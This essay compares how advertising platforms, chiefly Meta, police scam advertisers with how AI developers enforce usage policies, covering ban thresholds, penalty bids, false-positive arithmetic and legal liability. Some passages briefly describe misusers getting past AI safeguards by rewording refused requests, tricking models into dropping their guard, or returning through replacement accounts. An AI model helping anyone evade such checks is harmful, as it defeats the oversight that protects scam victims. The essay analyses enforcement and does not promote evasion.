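# What the Policing of Scam Advertisements Teaches about Enforcing AI Usage Policies

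## How advertising platforms and AI developers police their customers

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, sells advertising space, and Google sells it beside its search results and on other websites. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sell the use of AI models. All four deal with customers they have never met, who open accounts online and often start work the same day. Each company publishes rules on what its customers may do, which AI developers call usage policies or acceptable-use policies.

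Scams are banned everywhere, and advertising platforms have spent many years trying to keep them out, with poor results. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta's platforms showed 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, according to estimates by Meta's own staff. AI developers began similar work only recently, and they face some of the same scammers.

### How an advertisement reaches a user

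An advertiser on Meta starts with a Business Account, which contains an advertising account, Facebook Pages and the user accounts of the people who run them. The advertiser then submits an advertisement with pictures or video, text, a choice of audience, and a link to a web page. Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* describes a review that starts automatically, relies mainly on software and usually finishes within 24 hours, before the advertisement runs. Google's *About the ad review process* says most reviews finish within one business day, and any edit triggers a new review. Both companies also check the linked page, since a harmless picture can lead to a fraudulent shop. Google's software sends cases that depend on context to human reviewers. According to Google's *What happens if you violate our policies*, the reviewers' decisions then help train the software.

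An approved advertisement is shown only if it succeeds in an auction, which the platform runs for each opportunity to show one. The highest bidder can lose, because platforms also weigh factors such as the advertisement's quality. According to Google's *Auction*, the system finds the advertisements whose keywords match a search, removes the ineligible ones (including any that failed review), and ranks the rest by a score that combines the bid with the advertisement's quality and a few other factors. Instagram calculates a "total value score" from the bid, the estimated chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, and a quality score based partly on how many people hide the advertisement.

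A platform can also use the auction to penalize suspected scammers without banning them. Horwitz found that, before the bidding, Meta's systems estimate the odds that an advertiser is committing fraud, and that a likely scammer who falls below the threshold for a ban has to pay more to win. This surcharge is called a penalty bid.

Once an advertisement is live, users can report it and the platform can review it again at any time. Reports help only if the platform acts on them. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that Facebook and Instagram users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent. Those reports concerned private messages, not paid advertisements, but they suggest how often a platform can fail to act on valid reports.

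Google's *About enforcement procedures for repeat violations* sets out penalties that increase in steps. A first breach of a policy earns a warning, and the next earns a strike and a three-day hold, during which the account can't run ads. A second strike within 90 days brings a seven-day hold, and a third within 90 days of the second brings suspension. To end a hold, the advertiser must fix the problem and sign an acknowledgement, or win an appeal. These steps apply to violations involving clickbait, tobacco and bail bonds, among other things. For violations it calls "egregious", Google suspends the account without warning, along with related accounts (such as those that share a payment method) and any new account the advertiser opens. Meta could be slower. According to a 2024 document that Horwitz saw, a small advertiser had to collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta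 blocked it.

### How a request reaches an AI model

A request is whatever a person or program sends to a model, which usually starts to answer within seconds. Some requests come through the developer's own app, where the developer deals directly with the user. Others come through a programming interface (API), which lets a business build the model's answers into its own product. The people who use that product are the business's customers, and the developer may know nothing about them. A reseller, such as a cloud company that buys access and sells it on, adds another layer between the developer and the user.

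Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds everyone along all of these routes, including the end users of other firms' products. But Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* lets each business decide whether to pass along an identifier for each of its users, and suggests that the business itself require sign-ups, keep records, and warn or suspend repeat offenders. Without identifiers, the developer sees one abusive user among ten thousand only as a few bad requests from an otherwise respectable account. It can warn the business or cut it off, but it cannot tell which user is responsible.

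A developer can step in at three points:

- **The model's own refusal.** Training teaches the model to turn some requests down. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the aim for violence: ChatGPT should refuse tactics and planning, yet still discuss violence as news or history, if need be with the operational detail left out.
- **A request classifier.** This is an automatic filter that judges each message to or from the model. In Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the filters are themselves versions of Claude, and several can run at once, each looking for one kind of harm. When a filter fires, Anthropic can slip extra instructions to the model to steer the answer, or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether.
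- **Action against the account.** Anthropic may warn, throttle, suspend or terminate. Here the evidence can be a pattern that no single message reveals. Anthropic condenses individual interactions into summaries and then analyses the summaries, which can expose an influence operation whose every message looks dull. At OpenAI, trained staff read flagged conversations in context, and a ban can extend to the same person's other accounts.

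The first two act on a message and leave the sender free to try again. This is a bigger weakness for AI developers than for advertising platforms, because a user can reword a refused request in ten seconds, while a rejected scammer may wait a day for a decision on the next ad.

Advertising platforms can also learn of scams from complaints, because some of the people who see a scam advertisement will recognise it. When a model drafts a phishing email (a message that tricks people into giving up passwords or money), only the person who asked for it sees the answer. The victim sees the email later, and nothing on it shows which model wrote it, if any did. AI developers therefore have to find most misuse themselves. Anthropic compares account activity with normal patterns, checks its findings against outside reports and monitors hacker forums. Developers also cannot take back an answer once the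 model has given it, whereas Meta can remove an advertisement that is still running.

### Why an accurate detector accuses so many innocent people

Any such check can produce false positives, in which the company wrongly treats a legitimate customer or request as a violation, and false negatives, in which it lets a real violation through. Detection software typically estimates the probability of wrongdoing, so the company has to choose a ban threshold, the probability above which it closes an account. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. Meta set its threshold at 95 per cent for advertisers it suspected of fraud.

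Even with a very good detector, the share of flagged accounts that are innocent depends heavily on how common violators are. If a service has a million customers, of whom 1,000 are violators, a detector that flags 99 per cent of violators and 1 per cent of everyone else will flag 990 violators and 9,990 honest customers. Closing all 10,980 accounts would be a mistake in about ten of every eleven cases.

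In general, if *p* is the base rate (the share of customers who are violators), *d* the share of violators the detector catches and *f* the share of honest customers it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{share of accused who are guilty} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. If one customer in ten is a violator, the same detector flags 99,000 violators and 9,000 innocent customers, so 92 per cent of its accusations are correct. A company that quotes only its detector's accuracy therefore tells the public very little about how many of its bans are just. It also needs some idea of the base rate of violators, which is hard to measure because the most skilled ones go unnoticed.

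The company can do better, but every option has a drawback. Suppose it raises its threshold until the detector wrongly flags only one honest customer in 10,000 and catches 60 per cent of violators. It now accuses about 100 innocent people and 600 guilty ones, but 400 violators remain on the service. Alternatively, it can keep the sensitive setting and have a person review every flag. At ten minutes each, 10,980 flags take 1,830 hours, about a year's work for one reviewer, for a single check of a fairly small service.

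Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. The reversals don't measure the false-positive rate, because many people who lose an account never appeal, and some who do appeal broke the rules.

Wrongful bans become more likely if an AI company judges customers by single messages. If a filter wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand and the errors fall at random, an honest customer who sends a thousand requests has a 63 per cent chance of being flagged at least once. Banning customers after one flag would therefore remove the heaviest legitimate users first. Under Anthropic's policy, a blocked output does not by itself indicate a violation, and warnings to API customers depend on thresholds of bad behaviour across the whole account, according to its help page.

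Errors are not really random, though. A security researcher testing her own company's network asks much the same questions as an attacker, so the filter flags her repeatedly but never flags a novelist. Counting flags does not help her. This is one reason developers offer some customers verified access, which gives them wider permission in return for proof of who they are and what they do.

Whether a missed scam counts as a false negative depends on the rule being enforced. Police in Singapore once gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Horwitz reported that Meta's staff concluded only 23 per cent broke its policies; the rest broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". These included offers of designer clothes at 80 per cent off and promotions for fake concert tickets. Under its own policies, Meta had missed nothing in those cases, though the victims would have counted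 them as misses.

### The careless and the determined

Most of the measures above rely on customers wanting to follow the rules. Google says it starts with a warning because mistakes happen. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* likewise presents a warning as a chance to adjust. This approach suits careless rule-breakers, such as a shop that writes a clickbait headline or a firm whose chatbot lacks the notice Anthropic requires telling customers they are talking to an AI. Once warned, they will usually fix the problem because they want to keep their accounts.

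The determined misuser wants the forbidden thing itself. In advertising, he is the scammer whose whole business is fraud, so he has no compliant version of his advertisement to go back to. Google's *Piloting a new 'strikes' system to address repeat ad policy violations* counts phishing as egregious, along with opening new accounts to get round a suspension. The AI counterpart resembles the person described in the platform abuse section of Anthropic's policy, who spreads activity over many accounts to avoid detection, automates sign-ups, pays with stolen cards, borrows another person's account after a ban, tricks the model into dropping its guard, or resells access without permission. Some determined misusers are organisations with staff and budgets. In its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), Anthropic described state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms that had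 used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites.

A warning shows a deliberate violator where the line is, and he can adjust until the detector no longer flags him. A ban costs him only the price of a replacement account, which may be new, bought or rented. An honest customer banned by mistake has no spare account and no one to supply one, so she loses her advertising or her work tools until someone reads her appeal. The same penalty therefore falls hardest on the people who least deserve it. I think this is the most awkward fact about enforcement by ban, and a better detector only partly fixes it.

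A determined violator and an honest customer can look identical on the first offence, and a company often has only that offence to go on. Google skips the warning when the harm is severe enough. This catches some determined violators early, but a mistake then means that an honest advertiser immediately loses the account.

How well a company stops determined violators depends on the resources that checking takes, how banned customers return, and how much it earns from them. Checking takes computing time and reviewers' hours that could go to other projects. According to the Reuters documents, Meta ordered its safety staff around 2023 to restrict their use of computing resources while it spent heavily on virtual reality and AI. Banned customers can return through replacement accounts or through a reseller that doesn't vet its customers. Companies also earn money from violators until they ban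 them, and Meta internally calls this income "violating revenue".

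## Meta's 95 per cent rule for banning suspected scammers

Meta banned an advertiser for suspected fraud only when its systems were at least 95 per cent sure. Below that threshold, it charged probable scammers more for ads as a penalty. Horwitz reconstructed these rules from several years of internal documents, in a Reuters series that won a Pulitzer Prize. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told him that the documents gave a selective and distorted view of the company's work.

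### What the threshold implies

A ban threshold contains a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is, even if nobody ever wrote that judgement down. Suppose Meta's software estimates the probability *p* that an advertiser is a scammer. If Meta bans the advertiser, there is a chance of 1 − *p* that it has thrown out an honest business, at a cost *C*<sub>wrong</sub>. If Meta does nothing, there is a chance *p* that it has kept a scammer, at a cost *C*<sub>miss</sub>. The ban is the cheaper choice when

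$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{wrong}} < p\,C_{\text{miss}}$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{wrong}}}{C_{\text{wrong}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a wrongful ban and a missed scammer are equally bad, Meta should ban anyone who is more likely than not to be a scammer. A threshold of 0.95 makes sense only if *C*<sub>wrong</sub> is 0.95/0.05 times *C*<sub>miss</sub>, which means one wrongful ban is as bad as 19 missed scammers.

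Meta's 95 per cent threshold is high. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when it is at least about 91 per cent certain of guilt. Meta required more certainty than that to close an advertising account.

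If the software accurately scores 100 advertisers at 90 per cent, 90 of them are scammers and ten are honest. Meta's 95 per cent threshold implies that wrongly banning an honest advertiser does 19 times as much harm as leaving a scammer alone. By that measure, banning all 100 does 190 units of harm and leaving them alone does 90, so the rule keeps all 100, including the 90 scammers.

This reasoning depends on scores that match reality. If only 80 of every 100 advertisers with a score of 95 are scammers, Meta bans four times as many honest businesses at that score as it thinks. If 99 are, Meta is waiting for more certainty than it needs. Small changes to the threshold also have a large effect near the top of the scale: raising it from 95 to 97 per cent raises the implied ratio from 19 to about 32, and raising it to 99 per cent raises the ratio to 99. This matters because the County of Santa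 Clara's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), filed in a Californian court, alleges that Meta can raise the threshold to smooth its earnings or hit revenue targets. The county makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that it believes the claim but has not yet proved it.

### Who pays for each mistake

When Meta bans an honest advertiser, the business loses customers and Meta loses the business's ad spending. Meta still earns revenue from a scammer it fails to ban, while the people he defrauds lose money and honest advertisers have to bid against him.

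The threshold depends heavily on whose costs the formula includes. Suppose an advertiser earns Meta $1,000 a year, honest or not, and each scammer does $1,050 of damage to Meta's reputation. If only Meta's costs count, a wrongful ban costs $1,000 and a missed scammer costs $50, because the scammer's fees offset nearly all the damage. The threshold is then 1,000/1,050, or about 95 per cent. If the scammer's victims lose $5,000 and that counts too, the threshold falls to about 17 per cent. Including the honest business's own losses from a ban would raise it again. These numbers are invented, but a company could arrive at a rule like Meta's simply by leaving out the victims. If the damage to its reputation were smaller than the scammer's fees, it would have no financial reason to ban anyone.

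Meta's safety staff estimated in 2025 that its platforms were involved in about a third of all successful scams in the United States, and Fortune (2025) linked these to more than $50 billion in consumer losses. That total includes scams that began with a message or a free listing, so it can't be compared directly with the $7 billion a year that Meta earned worldwide from "higher risk" scam advertisements. But if even a fifth of the losses came through paid advertisements, American victims alone lost more than that $7 billion.

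Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) argues that scams hurt the company too, because they undermine trust in the advertising system on which it depends. Rob Leathern, who ran Facebook's work on verifying political advertisers until 2020, also sees a lot of risk to Meta's business from doing too little. Both are probably right about the long run, but distrust builds up slowly and across the whole platform, whereas a ban reduces the next quarter's revenue.

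Some of Meta's internal choices suggest that it gave more weight to avoiding wrongful bans than to stopping scams. In 2022 it classed scam advertisements as a "low severity" problem, a matter of bad user experience. It told staff to concentrate on scammers who posed as celebrities or big brands because, according to one document from that year, those scams risked upsetting public figures and advertisers and so reducing revenue. The Wall Street Journal, which the County of Santa Clara quotes, found that Meta had put avoiding mistaken takedowns ahead of safety concerns. In the first half of 2025 Meta also limited the revenue it could lose by acting against suspect advertisers to 0.15 per cent of its total, though Stone says this was not a hard limit.

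### Eight flags for one advertiser, 500 for another

Meta also counted strikes, and the number it allowed depended on the advertiser's size. It didn't block a small advertiser until it had at least eight fraud flags, while some big spenders, which Meta called "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes without being shut down. According to a 2024 document seen by The Wall Street Journal, some scam advertisers could collect between eight and 32 automated strikes before removal, or between four and 16 if Meta employees had personally escalated the problem.

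Waiting for more than one flag is sensible. Suppose 1 per cent of advertisers are scammers, and a scammer is ten times as likely as an honest advertiser to set off a given flag. The chance that an advertiser is a scammer is then about 9 per cent after one flag, 50 per cent after two, 91 per cent after three and 99 per cent after four. On these assumptions, the fourth flag takes the advertiser past Meta's 95 per cent threshold, and waiting for another four only gives a scammer more time to run ads.

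The calculation treats each flag as independent evidence, but often it isn't. A filter may wrongly flag every advertisement from an honest seller of investment courses for the same reason. This is a fair argument for requiring more than four flags or, better, for having a person review the account after the second or third.

An advertiser's size also complicates counting strikes. A retailer that places 100,000 advertisements will get 500 false flags if the filter wrongly flags one in 200, and nobody should close its account for that. The share of its advertisements that break the rules would be a better guide than the number of strikes. But in 2024 Meta found that more than half the advertisements from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 biggest advertisers worldwide, broke its rules against deceptive practices, and it kept the company as a customer and charged it more. Meta says it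 later cut ties with Beijing Tengze, but did not tell Reuters when.

Meta's habit of removing scam advertisements without banning the advertiser had similar results. The County of Santa Clara cites work by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, on 63 scam advertisers that Meta had authorised to run political advertisements. Meta took down individual advertisements from these accounts, yet 30 of the 63 went on advertising, and six of them paid Meta more than $1 million each before it disabled them. One advertiser ran 59 identical scam advertisements, and Meta removed more than three-quarters of them but let the advertiser keep uploading copies.

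### Charging suspects more

Meta introduced penalty bids in 2024, and in documents from that summer it described them as a centrepiece of its work against scams. Meta has not published the formula, but a simple auction shows how such a penalty can work.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays only what it needed to bid to beat the runner-up. Suppose a suspected scammer bids $10 for a batch of views, an honest rival bids $6 and a third advertiser bids $4. Without a penalty, the suspect wins and pays $6. If Meta multiplies the suspect's bid by 0.75 before comparing it with the others, the bid counts as $7.50 and still wins, but the suspect pays $8, the bid needed to match the rival's $6 (0.75 × $8 = $6). If Meta multiplies by 0.5 instead, the suspect's bid counts as only $5, so the rival wins and pays $5, just enough to beat the suspect.

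| Meta's treatment of the suspect | What his $10 bid counts as | Winner | Price Meta receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | $10.00 | Suspect | $6 |
| Bid multiplied by 0.75 | $7.50 | Suspect | $8 |
| Bid multiplied by 0.5 | $5.00 | Rival | $5 |
| Ban | none | Rival | $4 |

A mild penalty earns Meta more than doing nothing, as long as the suspect still wins the auction, but a heavy one costs it money, and in this example a ban costs it the most. Meta really runs a vast number of auctions with different bidders, so the same penalty will raise the price the suspect pays in some and make the suspect lose others. Horwitz accordingly described the financial effect as mixed, because Meta would sell fewer scam advertisements but make more on the ones it did sell.

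The penalty also drives out scams with the lowest earnings per view first. A scammer who earns $20 from the same batch of views can bid $20, and he still beats the rival's $6 after Meta halves his bid to $10. He pays $12 and carries on. The scams that survive therefore tend to be those that take the most from their victims. An honest shop that Meta wrongly suspects can lose auctions it would otherwise win. If the views are worth $7 to the shop and Meta multiplies its bid by 0.75, it loses to the $6 rival. But losing some auctions is far better for the shop than losing its account, which is the best argument for using penalties in doubtful cases.

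Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests in the months after the launch showed fewer scam reports and a slight fall in overall advertising revenue. But in a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2025), Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal called the surcharge in effect a "scam tax" that gave Meta an additional, lucrative source of revenue.

If Stone's account of the test is right, the programme as a whole did not make Meta richer than it would have been without penalties, which is evidence against the idea that Meta designed it to make money. But the test compared penalties with doing nothing, not with banning the same advertisers, which would presumably have cut scams further and cost Meta more. In February 2026 the Stop Scams Caucus (2026), a bipartisan group in the US House of Representatives, asked Meta for evidence on a similar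 question, namely how well higher prices deter fraud compared with more proactive methods.

The fall in reports is also hard to interpret because Stone did not give its size. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, doubted that anyone should celebrate fewer scam reports when Meta's own staff say the company fails to act on valid ones. People who have reported a scam and seen nothing happen may not bother the next time, so reports could fall even if scams do not.

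Craig Silverman, who writes for Indicator, a newsletter about online deception, has argued for years that platforms should give what they earn from scam advertisements to victims or to groups that fight scams. If Meta did this with penalty bids, the scammer in the example would still pay $8, so the deterrent would remain, but Meta would no longer earn more when he won the auction than when he lost.

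### What happened when users complained

Information from users can push a scammer's score towards the threshold, but only if someone reads it. In 2023, Meta's staff estimated that the company was mishandling 96 per cent of valid reports about fraudsters' messages. It acted properly on only about 4,000 a week. The staff's goal for improvement still allowed the company to dismiss up to 75 per cent of valid reports.

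A recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force found out what this meant in practice when a hacker took over her Facebook account in October 2024. The account soon displayed a fake employment badge with her face on it and a claim that she had become "crypto currency certified". She reported it several times and asked her friends to do the same, and she thinks Meta received more than 100 reports. About a month later, a former colleague, Mike Lavery, rang her. He had put C$40,000 into the scheme because he thought he was dealing with a friend. By the time Meta took the account down, at least four more of her military colleagues had lost money. Meta declined to comment on the case.

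This was a hijacked account and not a paid advertisement, so the 95 per cent rule did not apply. But complaints about advertisers did not always lead to action either. In 2025 a Meta employee began circulating a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser that had drawn the most user complaints about scams. Colleagues praised the idea. Reuters later checked five accounts named in one of these reports and found two still live more than six months later, one with advertisements for unlicensed online casinos. Meta removed both only after Reuters pointed them out, although users had complained about them and its own staff had named them in the report.

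Staffing explains part of this. According to a planning document for the first half of 2023, Meta had laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. Stone says the company has since substantially increased the number of people who work on scam advertising. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, still includes a provisional finding that Meta gave users inadequate tools to report scam advertisements, even when they had identified them. The Commission wants Meta to let users report suspected scams in bulk and to give its human reviewers enough training and resources. Meta can still contest the findings.

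### The letter and the spirit

The threshold applies to the probability that an advertiser has broken Meta's rules, so if a rule is narrow, even a perfect detector will give a low score to a real scammer whose advertisements don't break it. Of the 146 scams that Singapore's police reported, about 112 broke only the spirit of Meta's policies and would have passed at any threshold. They included job advertisements from people who falsely claimed to represent major technology companies.

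Meta's staff ran into the same problem. In April 2025 they found an account that purportedly belonged to Canada's prime minister and had run $250,000 worth of scam cryptocurrency advertisements. "Current policies would not flag this account!" one of them wrote. Stone said that Meta removed the advertisements for other reasons.

A company may have decent reasons to enforce the letter of its policy. Thousands of reviewers have to reach the same decision about the same advertisement, and honest advertisers need to know in advance what will get them banned. A rule against "scams in general" would leave reviewers to guess, because they usually have only a picture and a link to judge by. An advertisement for designer clothes at 80 per cent off may be a scam or a clearance sale, and one for concert tickets looks the same whether or not the tickets exist. The police in Singapore, by contrast, may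 have had complaints from victims to go on.

But none of this excuses a rule that lets someone falsely claim to be the prime minister of Canada, a claim anyone can check. The County of Santa Clara also argues that because Meta decides what counts as fraud, it can improve its record by defining common scams as something else. The county offers no proof that Meta has done this on purpose. Whatever the motive, a fall in the number of violations is weak evidence of less fraud unless the definition has stayed the same.

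### The case for a high threshold

Meta's defenders can point out that its broad estimates of fraud include many honest businesses. Reuters reported an internal projection that scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 per cent of Meta's revenue in 2024. Stone called this "rough and overly-inclusive". The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads 'might' have accounted for ...* (2026) covers remarks by Rima Amin, a security policy manager at Meta, at a London advertising conference. She said that the estimate included proven scams, merely suspicious advertisements, and advertisements from legitimate businesses that scammers appeared to have copied. She said real scams "might" have made up 3 to 4 per cent of revenue.

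If Amin is right, at least 60 per cent of the money in that broad category came from something other than real scams. Some of it came from illegal gambling or banned medicine, which Meta ought to remove anyway, but some came from honest firms that Meta would have banned under a low threshold. The copying makes this worse, because a good imitation makes the original look suspicious too. Even by her figures, Meta earned between $5 billion and $7 billion from scams in one year.

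Meta told reporters in March 2026 that it had taken down 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92 per cent of them before anyone reported them, according to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*. Stone said in November 2025 that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months. These figures suggest real effort, but the 92 per cent covers only the scam advertisements that Meta removed. It excludes those that ran undetected and those from advertisers whom Meta had judged 90 per cent likely to be scammers but kept.

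Another argument for caution is that when few advertisers are scammers, even a good detector accuses many innocent people. But scammers may not have been rare among new advertisers on Meta. An internal analysis from 2022 found that 70 per cent of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. If half of those were outright scammers, or 35 per cent of the total, then a mediocre detector that catches 90 per cent of scammers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else would be right about 83 per cent of the advertisers it flagged. Meta's rule would let those advertisers stay, though newcomers with no track record have much less to lose from a ban than established shops. Stone said that Meta routinely disables such new accounts, some on the day they are created.

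The best argument for a high threshold, oddly, is that bans don't work very well. If a banned scammer is back the next day with a replacement account, the ban has prevented only a small part of the harm, while an honest business suffers all of its own loss. Suppose a ban prevents a share *s* of the harm a scammer would do. The threshold becomes

$$\frac{C_{\text{wrong}}}{C_{\text{wrong}} + s\,C_{\text{miss}}}$$

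If a ban prevents only about 5 per cent of the harm, even a company that thinks banning an innocent advertiser is as bad as failing to ban a scammer should wait for 95 per cent certainty. This is a coherent defence of Meta's rule, but also a strong reason to make it harder for scammers to return, since every improvement justifies a lower threshold.

Critics mostly want Meta to use something between a ban and a surcharge. In February, the National Consumers League (2026) and thirteen other groups asked it to lower the threshold and to suspend, quarantine or investigate advertisers who pose a moderate risk. The formula supports this approach, because a short hold harms an honest business much less than a ban does. If a hold does a tenth of the harm and stops a scammer equally well, the ratio of 19 falls to 1.9 and the threshold to about 66 per cent. Meta could stay as cautious about permanent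 bans and still stop advertisers it rates 90 per cent likely to be scammers from advertising while someone checked them.

A hold does little harm only if the review comes quickly, and Meta's record with reviews is poor. It already sent suspect advertisements from its protected Chinese resellers for human review, but it kept them running while they waited, and the review could take days or never happen. Under a hold, the advertisements would stay offline until reviewed, so a delay would cost honest advertisers sales rather than let scammers take people's savings. Meta would also lose revenue for every day of delay, which would give it a reason to hire more reviewers.

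## Meta's revenue limit on enforcement, and the fines and lawsuits against it

In the documents that Horwitz saw, Meta's staff estimated that the company earned much more from advertisers who broke its rules than it could expect to pay in government fines over them.

Meta projected that 10.1 per cent of its 2024 revenue, about $16 billion, would come from scams and banned goods. Scam advertisements with a "higher legal risk", such as those falsely claiming to represent a famous brand or public figure, earned Meta an estimated $3.5 billion every six months. Staff regarded fines for scam advertising as certain and expected them to total as much as $1 billion, which the higher-risk advertisements would earn back in about 52 days.

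In a November 2024 strategy document, staff compared the same two amounts and concluded that the $3.5 billion almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". According to the document, Meta's leaders decided not to vet advertisers more strictly voluntarily, and to act only when regulators were about to step in. Stone denied that this was company policy.

A fine that Meta regards as certain has little effect on how many scammers it removes. If a regulator will charge $1 billion whether Meta shows 15 billion scam advertisements a day or 10 billion, removing 5 billion of them doesn't reduce the fine. A fine gives Meta a reason to remove more scammers only if it grows with the number of scams or if Meta can avoid it with a better record.

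Liability for victims' losses would grow with every scam. One internal analysis found that Meta could have to pay as much as $9.3 billion if Europe and Britain made it liable for what its users lost. A British regulator had already linked Meta's products to 54 per cent of all payment scam losses in 2023. Liability is expensive for a platform because a scammer has to take more from his victims than he spends on advertising, or he would give up. Suppose he pays Meta an amount *A* for advertisements and takes *L* from his victims, and the law makes Meta refund a share *r* of their losses. Meta loses money on him when

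$$r\,L > A$$

If a scammer takes $5 from victims for every $1 he spends on advertisements, Meta loses money on him once it has to refund more than 20 per cent of their losses. If it had to refund all of them, it would lose money on every scammer who was making a profit. Many victims never claim, so *r*, the share refunded, would stay below 1 even under a strict law, but Meta would still save money under such a law by banning a lot of scammers.

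### Why a ban costs less than the scammer was paying

Meta would probably lose much less than $16 billion a year if it removed all of these advertisers, because others would buy the space. In the earlier auction, banning the suspect costs Meta the $6 he was paying, but the honest rival then wins and pays $4, so the net loss is $2.

The net loss here is the gap between the second and third bids, so it shrinks as more advertisers compete. If the third bid were $5.70, the ban would cost Meta 30 cents. Meta has a huge number of advertisers, so there is probably a close third bid for most users.

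But the suspect also raises prices in auctions he loses. Suppose the honest rival bids $12, the suspect $10 and a third advertiser $4. The rival wins and pays $10 if the suspect takes part, but only $4 if he doesn't. Banning the suspect would cost Meta $6 that the rival would have paid. According to the Miami Herald, the County of Santa Clara alleges in its lawsuit that fraudulent advertisements raise the prices legitimate advertisers pay. If scammers often came second and few others bid, bans could cost Meta more than the scammers had been paying.

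In crowded auctions both losses are small, and honest advertisers who pay less per view may buy more views. Meta has not published its own estimate of the net loss, but it tells investors that its work against illicit advertising reduces its revenue and that the future effect "may be material".

### The $135 million limit

According to a document from February 2025, the team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions that cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue. That limit came to about $135 million of the $90 billion Meta took in during the first half of the year. "Let's be cautious," wrote the manager in charge. "We have specific revenue guardrails."

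How strict the limit was depends on whether Meta counted gross or net losses. The table compares it with the $3.5 billion that the riskiest scam advertisements earned in six months.

| Share of a banned scammer's spending that other advertisers replace | Scam revenue the team could remove | Share of the $3.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None (the limit counts gross losses) | $135 million | 4 per cent |
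| 80 per cent | $675 million | 19 per cent |
| 95 per cent | $2.7 billion | 77 per cent |

The team could hardly do anything if the first line is right, but if the last is right, it could remove most of the worst advertisements and stay within the limit. Another figure suggests that the first line is wrong. In 2025 Meta removed four fraudulent campaigns that had together been bringing in $67 million a month, which would come to about $400 million over six months, three times the limit. Meta may have counted net losses, it may have been willing to exceed the limit, or the campaigns may have fallen outside this team's budget. Stone said the limit figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, which fits the second possibility.

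Even a soft limit on lost revenue changes which scammers a team goes after. Staff with a fixed allowance can remove many small scammers for the same lost revenue as one big one, and Meta did let some big spenders collect more than 500 strikes. The allowance also covered honest advertisements that Meta blocked by mistake. Each mistake left less of the allowance for removing real scammers, which gave the team another reason to wait until it was nearly certain that an advertiser was a scammer.

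A company can have good reasons to limit the revenue it loses to enforcement. A faulty filter could quickly block thousands of honest shops, and a limit would help the company notice the mistake. But a limit meant only to catch errors would count only revenue from honest advertisements. Meta's manager noted that the company's limit also counted revenue from scams, so the team would move closer to it by correctly blocking them.

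### Falling targets and nearly level income

In October 2024 executives presented Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, with what they called a moderate approach to scams. Meta would concentrate on countries where it feared regulators would act soon, instead of cracking down everywhere at once. After the meeting, the executives in charge set targets to reduce the share of Meta's revenue that came from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1 per cent in 2024 to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025, 6 per cent by the end of 2026 and 5.8 per cent in 2027. In some countries, Meta hoped to cut scam advertisements by as much as half in 2025.

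Meta's revenue is growing quickly, so its income from rule-breaking advertisers falls more slowly than their share of its revenue. In 2024 Meta took in $164.5 billion, and 10.1 per cent of that was about $16.6 billion. In the second quarter of 2026 it earned $59.36 billion from advertising, according to Tech Justice Law's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which several consumer groups filed in one of the lawsuits against Meta. At that rate it earns about $237 billion a year, and 6 per cent of that is $14.2 billion. Meta could therefore cut the share by two-fifths, as planned, and still earn only 14 per cent less from these advertisers than it did in 2024. If advertisements became more expensive in the meantime, the number of scams would have fallen by more than the income.

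The starting point for the target is uncertain too. Stone says the 10.1 per cent figure was too inclusive and that Meta later settled on a lower one, which he declined to give. If he is right, Meta could meet part of its target just by counting more accurately.

### What Section 230 protects

Governments can make scams cost Meta more. If the European Commission confirms its provisional findings, it could fine the company up to 6 per cent of global turnover, according to *Brussels charges Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Stanciuc, 2026). On annual turnover of $237 billion, the maximum fine would be about $14 billion, roughly what Meta would earn from violators in a year if it meets its 2026 target. The Commission could also impose a much smaller fine, or none.

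American victims have had little success in making Meta pay, largely because of Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of material that someone else provided. Congress wanted services to be able to remove some of what people posted without becoming liable for the rest. Meta argues in its *Defendant's Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that deciding which advertisements to show and which to remove is the core of what a publisher does. On this view, Section 230 protects Meta even when it decides badly, and *r* in the formula above is close to zero.

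But the protection does not cover what a company writes itself, and it may not cover what a company promises. In most lawsuits over scam advertising, the plaintiffs argue that the protection does not apply for one of these two reasons.

### Whether Meta's rules are a promise

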